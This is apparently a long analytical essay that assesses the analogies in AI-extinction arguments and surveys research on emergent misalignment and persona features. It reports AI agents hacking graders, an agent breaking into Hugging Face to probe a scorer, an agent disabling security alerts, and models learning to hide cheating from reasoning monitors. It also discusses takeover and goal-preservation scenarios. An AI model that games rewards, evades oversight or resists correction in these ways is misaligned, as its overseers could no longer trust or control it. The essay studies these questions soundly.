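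In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second would make about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while evolution makes one. Nearly all the learning therefore happens within a person's lifetime, without supervision from evolution. Pope also denies that humans "trained" in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. A person born today learns from today's surroundings, so ancient and modern people are the products of separate training runs. This point is weaker, because people today still learn partly from rewards that evolution fixed in the ancestral environment, such as a largely innate taste for sweetness.

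AI developers, by contrast, choose the rewards and the training data. They also test models in situations designed to expose faults, look for clues inside the network, and can retrain a model that goes wrong. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* therefore compares training to dog breeding. People bred dogs to get on with humans, and many breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. Even this comparison is only partly reassuring, because the post imagines superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with owners who love them more.

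### How much of the evolution analogy survives

MIRI's Rob Bensinger agrees that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked. In Bensinger (2025), *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says that the argument was never simply that evolution failed and so engineers will fail. Evolution illustrates a more specific point, that the link between what a process trains for and what the trained mind ends up wanting is "complex and contingent by default". He then restates the argument without evolution:

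- Training for success tends to produce minds with many competing drives, which balance out to success in training.
- Today's models show signs of such drives.
- Developers' fixes tend to hide the problems without removing the causes. For example, a model may behave well until the user switches to Portuguese.

This version is better because researchers can check it. The experiments on o3 support the second claim, since the model increasingly sided with its grader during training. The third is harder to assess. Barnett and colleagues consider the same history of fixes a success, because models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI found and patched problems.

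Gradient descent adjusts every number, which is also only partly reassuring. This precision makes the rewarded behaviour more reliable, but, as with the coin-collecting program, it doesn't determine which goal produces that behaviour. Developers' control over the data helps more, though only against faults they have thought to look for.

Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. He imagines a carmaker run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but other carmakers can learn nothing from the explosions. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, because the mechanism usually differs in some way.

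Bayes' rule shows what is right in each position. Suppose someone is undecided between two theories, that training usually instils the intended goal and that it usually does not. Then they learn about contraception:

odds that training usually fails = odds before × P(human result | usually fails) / P(human result | usually works)

Suppose evolution were just like AI training, and the human result had a probability of 20% if training usually works and 95% if it usually fails. Someone who thought it 50% likely that training usually fails should then raise that estimate to 83%. But if evolution is so indirect that the human result had an 80% probability even if training usually works, the estimate should rise only to 54%. The differences between evolution and AI training therefore reduce the evidence from fairly strong to weak, but don't eliminate it.

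Another difficulty is deciding which parts of the human story to carry over. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* observes that sweeteners may bring people closer to what evolution selected for, since too much sugar harms health and fertility. People also don't starve from eating sweetener in place of food. Humans have become extremely numerous, so they are hardly a disaster by the standard of reproductive success. The analogy supports the claim that there could be a mismatch between training and goals, but it is much less informative about whether the mismatch would be catastrophic.

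### Humans and apes

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends largely on what people do. All great apes other than humans are now endangered, mostly because people hunt them and use the forests where they live, not because anyone set out to exterminate them. By analogy, humanity could lose control of its future to a more intelligent AI that bore it no ill will.

Individual intelligence probably did not produce this result by itself. A person alone in a forest has no great advantage over a chimpanzee. Pope argues that improvements in the brain mattered little until culture let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. The analogy may still apply to AI, which has something similar to culture. Language models start with much of what people have written down, and a company can give every copy what one copy has learned.

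Apes did not build humans. They could not test early humans, read their reasoning or switch them off, and they did not know they were about to lose control of their habitat. People have at least some of the advantages over AI that apes lacked over humans. The comparison is good evidence that a large difference in ability can lead to a large difference in power, but it gives little reason to think that people could not prevent the difference from arising or make sure that the AI shared their values.

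The ape comparison is also poor evidence for extinction. Transformer, a publication about AI, objects in its *Book Review* that Yudkowsky and Soares do not have a compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around. One plausible explanation is that some people care about monkeys and give up relatively little by leaving them some forest. An AI with no concern for people would lack the first reason. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether humanity would survive, which depends on what the AI values.

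### The European conquest of the Americas

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and within about two years the Aztec Empire had fallen. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men. Proponents use these cases to argue that a newcomer can defeat a far larger society even if it lacks comparable resources at the start.

The Spaniards were not more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had steel weapons, horses and guns, but Cortés also had tens of thousands of allied soldiers from peoples hostile to the Aztecs, and Pizarro arrived in the aftermath of an Inca civil war. Smallpox, which the Spaniards had not planned, also killed enormous numbers of people in both empires.

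An AI might have some of these advantages. It could recruit human allies and exploit rivalries between countries, and a sufficiently capable one might design a disease. But it would begin on computers that its opponents owned, and it could not count on luck like the smallpox epidemic. The Aztecs drove Cortés's army out of their capital in 1520, and he came back the next year with more allies, but an AI that revealed itself too early might not get a second attempt.

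The famous conquests are also a biased sample, since people mostly remember those that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. A fair estimate of how often small forces with better technology defeat large societies must include expeditions like his.

The conquests show that a small group can overthrow an empire, but not that a superintelligence would probably succeed. They are also closer to disempowerment than to extinction, because many Indigenous peoples survived, with terrible losses, under governments they had not chosen.

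### The charge that the argument cannot be tested

Barnett and colleagues object more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables instead of evidence. Nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is fiction. The chapter on misalignment spends about 800 words on two aliens discussing Earth and more than 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, but contains almost no experimental research. In response to the suggestion that AI might improve slowly, Yudkowsky and Soares describe captive dragons that will roast their captors however slowly they grow up. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them safer. They are right, because an analogy to something invented can only illustrate a claim, since there are no facts about the invented thing to infer anything from.

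They also call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about AI weaker than superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to a model's friendly behaviour, because companies train models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

The same test applies to this comparison. Suspecting the colleague is silly because people have long experience of colleagues and cookies, and poisoners are very rare. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. Companies also reward models directly for seeming helpful, so friendliness is weaker evidence of a model's motives than of a colleague's. It is still some evidence, though, and a theory that could explain any behaviour would deserve little confidence.

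In a line-by-line response, LessWrong forum user S.K. argues that no existing model could survive independently or take over the world, so it would gain nothing by trying. That plausibly explains why nobody has caught a model trying, but it also means that the absence of attempts is not evidence for either side.

The prediction that the first misaligned superintelligence will kill everyone can be tested only once, when it will be too late to use the result. But some of the premises imply predictions that could be tested earlier and could have turned out false. If training tends to instil a concern with scores, researchers should be able to detect it in models, as they did in o3 but not in Olmo 3. Instrumental convergence implies that agents with different tasks will seek the same means, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

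Both results came after Barnett and colleagues published their essay, so its claim that there is no evidence is now too strong. They could answer that they had already named *reward hacking*, or gaming the score, as one of the most plausible risks. They deny that such behaviour leads to extinction, and nothing that happened in July shows that they are wrong about this.

Their own forecast has a similar problem, because it also argues from analogy. They expect companies to make AI safe as engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, finding faults and fixing them. This depends on people being able to correct the technology after it fails, and nobody can test whether they could correct an AI able to resist. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AI resembles Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. That would give people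 time to learn, if the faults appeared during that period.

### Collier's criticism and MIRI's reply

Some of the book's critics also worry about superintelligence. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), complains that the book is full of examples that "don't quite make sense". One is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that declared its love for a journalist and tried to break up his marriage. Yudkowsky and Soares present Sydney as a sign that AI develops into something alien, but Collier thinks it acted like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which is very human. She adds that such open hostility had become extremely rare by 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users.

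Max Harms of MIRI replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that nobody knows whether Sydney had jealous motives or any motives at all. The caution is reasonable, but it also makes Sydney poor evidence of *alien* motives. The dispute matters less than it may seem, because the extinction argument does not need AI to be alien. As S.K. points out, human drives have led to genocide.

Collier's more serious objection is that the conclusion never changes. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI's mind by hand, and expected its values to go wrong. Companies now train neural networks that nobody fully understands, and the book treats this lack of understanding as a reason to expect the same outcome. Collier calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Harms replies that there were always several problems, including that nobody knew how to write down the right values.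 Two ways of building AI can carry the same danger, so the unchanged conclusion doesn't prove bad faith or bad reasoning. But readers should ask how strong the argument is when applied to neural networks, and not count the older argument twice.

They also disagree about whether humanity gets only one chance. Collier argues that if AI improves gradually, people can learn from failures that do not kill them. Harms compares the situation to an asteroid that people have time to deflect only once. Experience with spacecraft would help, but the one attempt would still have to work. But this comparison works only if an AI will at some point be able to defeat everyone. Collier replies to Harms that being smarter than people does not guarantee this, because work such as biological engineering may require slow experiments however intelligent the planner is.

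Collier makes a similar point about Sable, the AI in the book's takeover story, which gets round safeguards that had contained earlier models. It may be true that any safeguard fails against a sufficiently intelligent AI, but in her words, "this is a parable, not an argument." She would accept that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she objects to the claim that it certainly would.

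### Which premises depend on analogy

Some parts of the extinction argument would lose very little without these comparisons, while others would lose a lot.

| Premise | Usual analogy | Support without the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| AI can far surpass people | Humans and apes | Strong: it already has in games such as Go, and computers can run many fast copies |
| Training can instil unintended goals | Evolution | Strong: experiments on game-playing programs and language models |
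| Those goals would lead AI to seek control | Evolution | Limited: some theorems and recent incidents, but much depends on how future developers train AI |
| A misaligned superintelligence would defeat people | Apes, conquest, chess | Limited: AI can break into well-defended test networks, but no experiment covers a whole takeover |
| Few or no people would survive | Apes, horses | Mostly reasoning about what the AI would value and what keeping people alive would cost it |

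Critics pay the most attention to the evolution analogy, but the premise it best supports no longer depends on it. The comparisons with apes and conquest matter more, because researchers cannot safely test a contest between humanity and a superintelligence. Both show that a less capable or less well-equipped group can lose control of its future. Neither comes close to justifying MIRI's estimate of more than 90%, since apes never had a chance to shape human goals and some conquerors lost.

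## The paperclip maximiser and King Midas

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which destroys everything else to make more. Because it is imaginary, it can only show what would follow from certain assumptions. Unlike evolution or the conquest of the Inca Empire, it provides no evidence about what happens in practice. The same is true of King Midas and the other old stories about wishes that people use to explain the danger.

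### Bostrom's two sentences

The paperclip maximiser takes up only two sentences of the 2003 paper that people usually cite for it, though later writers have turned it into a long story. In the first sentence, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal might be "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. In the second, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goals. The machine then turns all of the Earth, then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

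This outcome depends on four assumptions: a very intelligent machine can have a worthless goal, as the orthogonality thesis allows; the goal has no limit, so more metal and energy are always useful; the machine values nothing else; and nobody can stop it. People could survive if any one of these were false. An AI with the goal of making only a thousand paperclips might need only a small factory, and one that cared even slightly about people might leave the Earth alone and mine asteroids.

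A superintelligent machine could harm people without hating them. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, makes this point in reply to Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, who thought that fears of "evil" AI projected emotions such as vengeance onto computers. Torres notes that builders who destroy ant colonies to put up houses have nothing against ants. Popular accounts still make the absence of malice their main lesson, as in IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026). The paperclip thought experiment conveys this well because making paperclips is clearly not a malicious goal.

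### A bad order or a goal nobody chose

*The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that the version people often hear gives them the wrong idea of the problem. In that version, John asks a superintelligent AI called Mary to get him as many paperclips as she can. Mary takes this literally. She empties his bank account, opens factories, turns the Eiffel Tower into paperclips and kills everyone with a biological weapon so that nobody can switch her off.

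Yudkowsky had a different story in mind. According to GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry from the LessWrong community's wiki, he has said that the people in it give the AI some other goal, and the AI ends up with one that seems completely arbitrary to them. Nobody asked for paperclips. The entry now refers to "squiggles", tiny molecular shapes, presumably because a paperclip sounds too much like something a customer might order. (It is unclear who thought of the example. The entry credits a message by Yudkowsky to a mailing list, but Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* shows that an earlier version credited conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003.)

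John's story expresses the worry that people cannot state everything they want. If that were the only problem, an AI that worked out what people meant would solve it. In the same 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested that people could ask the superintelligence to help determine the real intention behind a request, which would make careless wording less dangerous.

Yudkowsky's story illustrates the worry that training may not give an AI the goal people intended, however well they describe it. Even an AI that knew its makers considered squiggles worthless could go on making them. Researchers call John's problem a failure of *outer alignment* and Yudkowsky's a failure of *inner alignment*.

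Bostrom's own sentence doesn't exactly fit either story, because his programmers make a design mistake and nobody gives the machine an order. Writers on AI risk also switch between the two. Torres writes that an AI with the goal of making paperclips "will simply do what it's told", which is John's version. A reader who knows only that version may reasonably conclude that the danger has passed, because language models are now good at understanding requests.

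The wiki entry lists similar examples with more respectable goals. An AI that wanted only to eliminate cancer could do it by vaporising everybody. One that wanted to increase the number of smiles, as a measure of happiness, might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. One that wanted to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, might turn all available matter into computers. People used AI to prove that hypothesis in November 2026 without any such result, but they had given the AI a problem to work on, which is different from building an AI that cares about nothing else.

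### What Midas adds

In the Greek myth, Midas asks Dionysus for the power to turn everything he touches into gold, and then finds that he can't eat. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the "King Midas problem" after him in *Human Compatible* (2019). An online outline, expanding.mind's *Human Compatible*, summarises the problem as a machine that achieves the wrong objective exactly. Midas suffers because his wish is granted as he stated it, and he never thought to mention something as obvious as his need to eat.

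Such a wish becomes more dangerous as the one granting it becomes more capable. For example, suppose Midas has 20 units of gold and 80 of food, and his well-being is √(gold × food). A servant who cares only about gold can turn each unit of food into a unit of gold.

| Food turned into gold | Gold | Food | Midas's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 10 | 30 | 70 | 45.8 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
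| 60 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 80 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is better than the one above by the servant's standard. If the servant can convert only 30 units, Midas is as well off as he can be, but a more capable servant with the same goal starves him. Norbert Wiener had this in mind when he wrote that human impotence had so far "shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly".

Torres suggests that getting 90% of human values right may not be enough, just as dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number does not reach someone who is 90% similar to the person you wanted. This comparison is more apt for a goal that leaves something out than for one that gets the proportions wrong. If the servant cared about both gold and food but gave gold nine times the weight, maximising gold^0.9 × food^0.1, it would stop at 90 units of gold and 10 of food. Midas's well-being would then be 30, which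 is much worse than 50 but much better than zero.

One important difference between the myth and the AI argument is that Dionysus lets Midas wash off his power in a river, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goal would try to stop people from changing it. But the two are alike in that the wish-granter can understand that the wish is a bad one. In Ovid's version, the god is sorry that Midas has not asked for something better, and grants the wish anyway.

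Russell's remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want, so that they ask permission and accept correction. Suppose a machine wants whatever Midas wants, and thinks there is a 90% chance that turning his dinner into gold would be worth 10 to him and a 10% chance that it would be worth −100. Going ahead has an expected value of −1 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100). If it asks first and he forbids the bad case, the expected value is 9. More generally, if *V* is the action's unknown value to him, then

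average of max(*V*, 0) ≥ max(average of *V*, 0)

so asking is never worse, provided that it costs nothing and Midas answers correctly. The benefit disappears once the machine is certain, even if it is wrong. The remedy also assumes that developers can build a machine that wants whatever people want, which is the very thing that goes wrong in Yudkowsky's version. A paperclip maximiser would gain nothing by asking Midas about his dinner.

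### The broom and the monkey's paw

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot remember the spell to stop it. The tale goes back to the second-century Greek writer Lucian (The Liberati, *Tech and the future part two*, 2026). The boy's order was sound, since he needed the water, and the danger came from his inability to stop the broom. In his 1960 article, Wiener used the story to explain the danger of machines that act faster than people can follow. If the boy had needed to look up the spell in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it.

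Wiener followed this with an example that closely resembles the paperclip maximiser. If somebody programmed a bottle factory for maximum productivity, its owner might go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Bankruptcy would limit the damage. Both stories are milder than Bostrom's because neither the factory nor the broom would resist being switched off.

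W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" is about side effects. A couple wish for £200 on a magic paw and receive that sum as compensation after machinery kills their son. Unlike Midas, who is harmed by the thing he asked for, they are harmed by how their wish is granted, and they find out only afterwards. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener explained that people normally get what they want by checking their progress and turning back when something looks wrong. A machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished removes this protection. He said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over.

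Wiener also told the tale of a fisherman who frees a jinni from a jar, but it fits the argument poorly. The jinni has vowed to kill whoever releases him, whereas the paperclip maximiser has no malice towards people. The fisherman also survives by flattering the jinni back into the jar, and few people who worry about superintelligence expect to outwit it.

### How well the image fits current AI

In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, an excerpt from the book *God AI*, the AI researcher Walsh (2026) applies the myth to prompts, arguing that a badly thought-out instruction to an advanced AI may have disastrous results. The obvious objection is that today's language models rarely take instructions so literally. If you ask one to order as many paperclips as it can, it will probably ask how many you need.

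A defender of Walsh could reply that an agent working alone for days has to interpret its instructions many times, often with nobody to ask. For example, the OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts in October may have been applying a ban on chat messages too broadly. The defender could also argue that an AI can understand what people meant without pursuing it. Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *varieties of doom*. He wrote that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but its final goal would be whatever the programmers' code represented.

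The post argues, against Bostrom, that before AI systems become superintelligent, they will probably understand what people mean when giving them goals. The order matters because, if programmers had to set a machine's goal while it was too simple to grasp what they meant, it might understand them only once it was powerful enough to resist correction. Developers today can describe what they want in ordinary language, see how a model interprets it, and retrain the model while it is still weak. This improves on the situation Bostrom described, but it does not ensure that a model will act on what it understands.

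The old stories fit training better than prompting. A training algorithm strengthens whatever raises the score, regardless of what the developers intended, which is the kind of literalness Wiener feared. When OpenAI penalised agents for suspicious reasoning, too much of this training taught them to cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning. A model trained on a score may understand English perfectly, but the people who designed the score can still, like Midas, get what they specified instead of what they wanted. They may also take longer than he did to notice.

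Reward-seeking is the closest thing in current systems to Yudkowsky's version, because no developer wants a model to have the goal of passing an automatic grader's checks, and that goal is worth nothing in itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to learn about a scorer whose requirements they could already have met. But a passing grade is a limited goal, so an agent that has passed its test has no use for more passes unless training also makes it want as much reward as possible.

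The analogy is also considerably weaker because current models have many conflicting tendencies, while the maximiser has only one. One of the July agents dropped a plan that might have helped the group cheat, because it would have meant manipulating a real person. Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would protect its goal applied only to one with "a clearly identified top goal", and he thought that people might not have one. He recommended building AI with such a goal, because a friendly machine could then be relied on to stay friendly. Developers have instead built systems that are more like people in this respect. That makes them less likely to sacrifice everything for one aim, but harder to predict, because we don't know which aims would guide a model if it became much more powerful.

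### A picture of our own fears?

In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), Erik Larson criticises the paperclip maximiser. He thinks we learn less about AI from such examples than about our intuitions and fears. He places it in a long tradition of thought experiments that includes Leibniz's mill, a thinking machine so large that a visitor could walk around inside it and would see only parts pushing against one another.

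Larson is right that the maximiser can't show how AI will behave, and Bostrom chose a goal that makes the outcome seem as pointless as possible. But a defender can say that the maximiser was never meant as a forecast. Many people assume that anything intelligent enough to conquer the world would want something worth having. One coherent counterexample is enough to show that this doesn't follow, even if nobody ever builds a paperclip maximiser. Thought experiments can also lead to testable predictions. Newton asked whether the force on a falling apple also held the Moon in its orbit, which led to calculations, and the worry about worthless goals has led to experiments on what models learn from their scores.

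A browser game gives some support to both of them. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips reveals why AI could be* describes the game, in which players make paperclips and buy upgrades until the factory almost runs itself. The writer and several colleagues quickly became addicted. The game lets players feel how an arbitrary number could absorb someone's attention, which is hard to convey in an argument. But that is a fact about human players, as Larson would expect, and they eventually stop playing because they also care about other things.

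### The company as a maximiser

The science fiction writer Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, offers the best-known alternative reading. He discusses Elon Musk's version, in which an AI that picks strawberries covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists find this plausible because their own companies already behave this way. He writes that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, "what it comes up with is no ..." (reproduced in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses of future*, 2022). He was far more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about such an AI. In a later podcast interview, quoted in downes.ca's *Ted Chiang*, he said that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism.

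The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts that companies resemble the imagined AI, since both pursue one thing and neglect much of what people value. People at Facebook know that offline friendships matter, but the company has little incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander argues that this resemblance doesn't count against the danger, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars doesn't show that engineers will never build such a plant. He adds that the theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky before the technology industry took it up.

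This is a good answer to the claim that the fear of AI is only projection. It doesn't address Chiang's criticism of companies, as some of Alexander's readers pointed out, and a person could consistently worry about both AI and companies.

Chiang also finds it odd that an AI could solve problems beyond any human and yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. A paperclip maximiser could evaluate its plan, but only by the number of paperclips it would produce. His objection is stronger against an AI with several values, because it could use some of them to criticise the others.

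Companies differ from the maximiser in ways that have protected people so far. They need workers and customers, they have to obey laws, and a company that makes far too many bottles goes bankrupt. Their employees can also refuse to carry out a harmful plan. The corporate reading is most useful for explaining who is likely to build a dangerous AI and why. Wiener saw this in 1964, when he condemned the "gadget worshiper" who admires machines because they never talk back, and compared the use of automation for selfish profit to sorcery. A company that replaced its staff with the obedient subordinates such a person wants would lose the employees who might have told it to stop.

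## The shoggoth as a picture of language models

Since the end of 2022, people who work on AI have shared a picture of a language model as a shoggoth, a monster covered in tentacles and eyes, wearing a small smiley-face mask. The shoggoth represents something that nobody understands, unlike the paperclip maximiser, which has a single, easily understood goal.

### From a drawing to a laptop sticker

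On 30 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Twitter user wrote that people couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and had modified it to make it understandable. Another user, TetraspaceWest, replied with a crude drawing of two nearly identical monsters, one labeled "GPT-3" and the other labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF", with a smiley-face mask on one tentacle. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet jokes, lists the drawing as the earliest known version of the meme.

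On 5 February 2023 a user called anthrupad posted a more elaborate drawing that labelled the stages of training. The monster's huge body represented pretraining, a pinkish human face fine-tuning on example answers, and a smiley face RLHF, the "cherry on top". With these labels, the joke could also be used to explain training. Goujon and Ricci report in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* that Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, did this in a series of posts that drew nearly 700,000 views.

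The New York Times introduced the shoggoth to a general audience on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction. The columnist Kevin Roose had seen a picture of the monster on the laptop of an AI executive, who called it "the most important meme in A.I." (Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023) reprints the passage).

Recognising the sticker was a sign of belonging, and Goujon and Ricci compare the drawing to a shibboleth. They found it on mugs, clothes and soft toys. One variant described a "Shoggoth GF", a girlfriend who tells you what you want to hear. A supporter of faster AI development asked whether the real shoggoth was "the doomers we made along the way". It is hard to tell how literally any of these people took the picture, but a commenter on Know Your Meme insisted that such drawings were "entirely unironic".

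### What the picture claims

Shoggoths come from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, a horror story he wrote in 1931. They are shapeless creatures that an ancient alien species bred as slaves, able to grow whatever organs a task required. Over time they developed minds of their own and rebelled. The Lovecraft scholar S. T. Joshi told CNBC that the parallels with AI "are not very exact".

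The drawing doesn't show the rebellion from the story. TetraspaceWest told Roose that the shoggoth stood for something that "thinks in a way that humans don't understand", and that this did not necessarily make it evil or sentient (quoted in O'Toole (2024), *Meme in AI*). But people who know the story may still see the shoggoth as hostile, and the tentacles may add to that impression. The historian Burton (2024), in *the octopus is back*, thinks the image caught on because an octopus suggests both an otherworldly intelligence and a stealthy creature that masters a vast territory.

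"Alien" and "hostile" are separate claims. A chess program works nothing like a human mind and threatens nobody, while a human tyrant can be very dangerous without being alien at all. As a description of language models, the picture makes roughly three claims:

- Pretraining produces something unlike a human mind.
- RLHF and other later training change only its surface.
- Whatever lies beneath may have aims of its own, and these may be hostile.

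### Is the unmasked model alien?

Some mistakes language models make are very strange. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe asking Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. It reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make some models comply with harmful requests but would not work on a person.

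In its overall behaviour, though, the monster may be more human than the mask. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared *base models*, which have had only pretraining, with versions trained further. The further training consistently made the models behave less like people, and the gap was wider in newer models. This makes sense, because a base model imitates all sorts of people, while later training favours a patient, knowledgeable assistant that resembles few of them.

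None of this shows that a base model works like a human mind. A program can predict storms well without working like a storm. The evidence therefore gives more support to calling language models "alien" for how they work than for what they do.

### Bad training that spreads

If good behaviour is only a mask, a little more training might remove it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found something like this by accident. They gave GPT-4o a short course of extra training, called *fine-tuning*, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including suggestions that users electrocute themselves. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

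*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice in eight other areas, such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Good advice in the same areas did not cause misalignment.

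The damage was easy to undo. When Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well. If so little training can remove or restore good behaviour, that behaviour seems shallow, as the drawing suggests.

But models differ enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test questions on the subject of the training. If a model behaves badly at a rate *r*₀ before fine-tuning and *r*₁ afterwards, its score is

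(*r*₁ − *r*₀)/(1 − *r*₀)

A model that went from behaving badly 20% of the time to 60% would score 0.5, because it had moved halfway from its starting rate to 100%. The average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to model size. Ministral also became less capable, which may account for part of its score. Qwen may have scored so low because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual network unchanged. Domingues and colleagues also ran each combination only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

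Other researchers doubt how much the effect means. *Position* (2026) reports that training on harmless but odd preferences produced misaligned answers at rates of 5.88% (preferences about art and other matters of taste) and 4.52% (toilet humour), compared with 4.01% in an earlier experiment with malicious code. A low rate of bad answers is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about malice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that models seemed to recover almost at once when trained on a few good examples, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. This gives reason to be cautious about quick recoveries in general.

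The effect matters more if ordinary training can cause it. Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks in its own training environments became misaligned in unrelated tests, although nobody had set out to teach them anything malicious. The UK AI Security Institute has reproduced this result with open models.

### Looking for the villain inside

Wang and colleagues also looked at what had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into a large number of "features", many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made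 the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of work on four open models. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time. Turning up a single feature in one model, without any harmful training, raised the figure to 62%. For comparison, they turned up 50 randomly chosen features in each model, and these almost never had such an effect.

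They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains, domination and dangerous machines or creatures. This suggests that the models learned the villain character from human writing. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same material did. A model may therefore learn what a villain is like by reading about villains without starting to answer like one.

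### The rival picture: a cast of characters

These results suggest a different picture, which Marks and colleagues call the *persona selection model*. To predict human writing, a network has to represent the many kinds of people and characters who appear in it. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. The network is like an author, and the assistant is a character in the author's story. On this view, harmful fine-tuning has replaced one character with another rather than pulled a mask off a monster.

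Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a network starts by giving a 98% probability to the assistant being an honest programmer and 2% to its being a malicious one. An honest programmer writes insecure code 1% of the time, and a malicious one writes it 50% of the time. After one piece of insecure code,

odds of malice = (0.02/0.98) × (0.50/0.01) ≈ 1

so the probability of malice has risen from 2% to about 50%. A second piece raises it to 98%. A malicious programmer would probably also give bad advice about money and health, so the change spreads.

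The same rule predicts that the problem would go away if the user had *asked* for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security. Honest and malicious programmers would then be equally likely to write it, so the odds would not change. Researchers have tried this, and the models did not become broadly misaligned. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

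This arithmetic does not match real training exactly. It implies that 6,000 pieces of insecure code would make malice so certain that 120 pieces of secure code could hardly affect it, yet GPT-4o recovered after training on the secure code. Marks and colleagues also think the strict version of this idea is too strong.

The two pictures differ in what they lead us to expect:

| | A shoggoth behind a mask | Only characters |
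|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour | May make no sense in human terms | Resembles people or characters in the training text |
| Text outside a conversation with the assistant | The shoggoth's own aims might show | The model simply continues the text |
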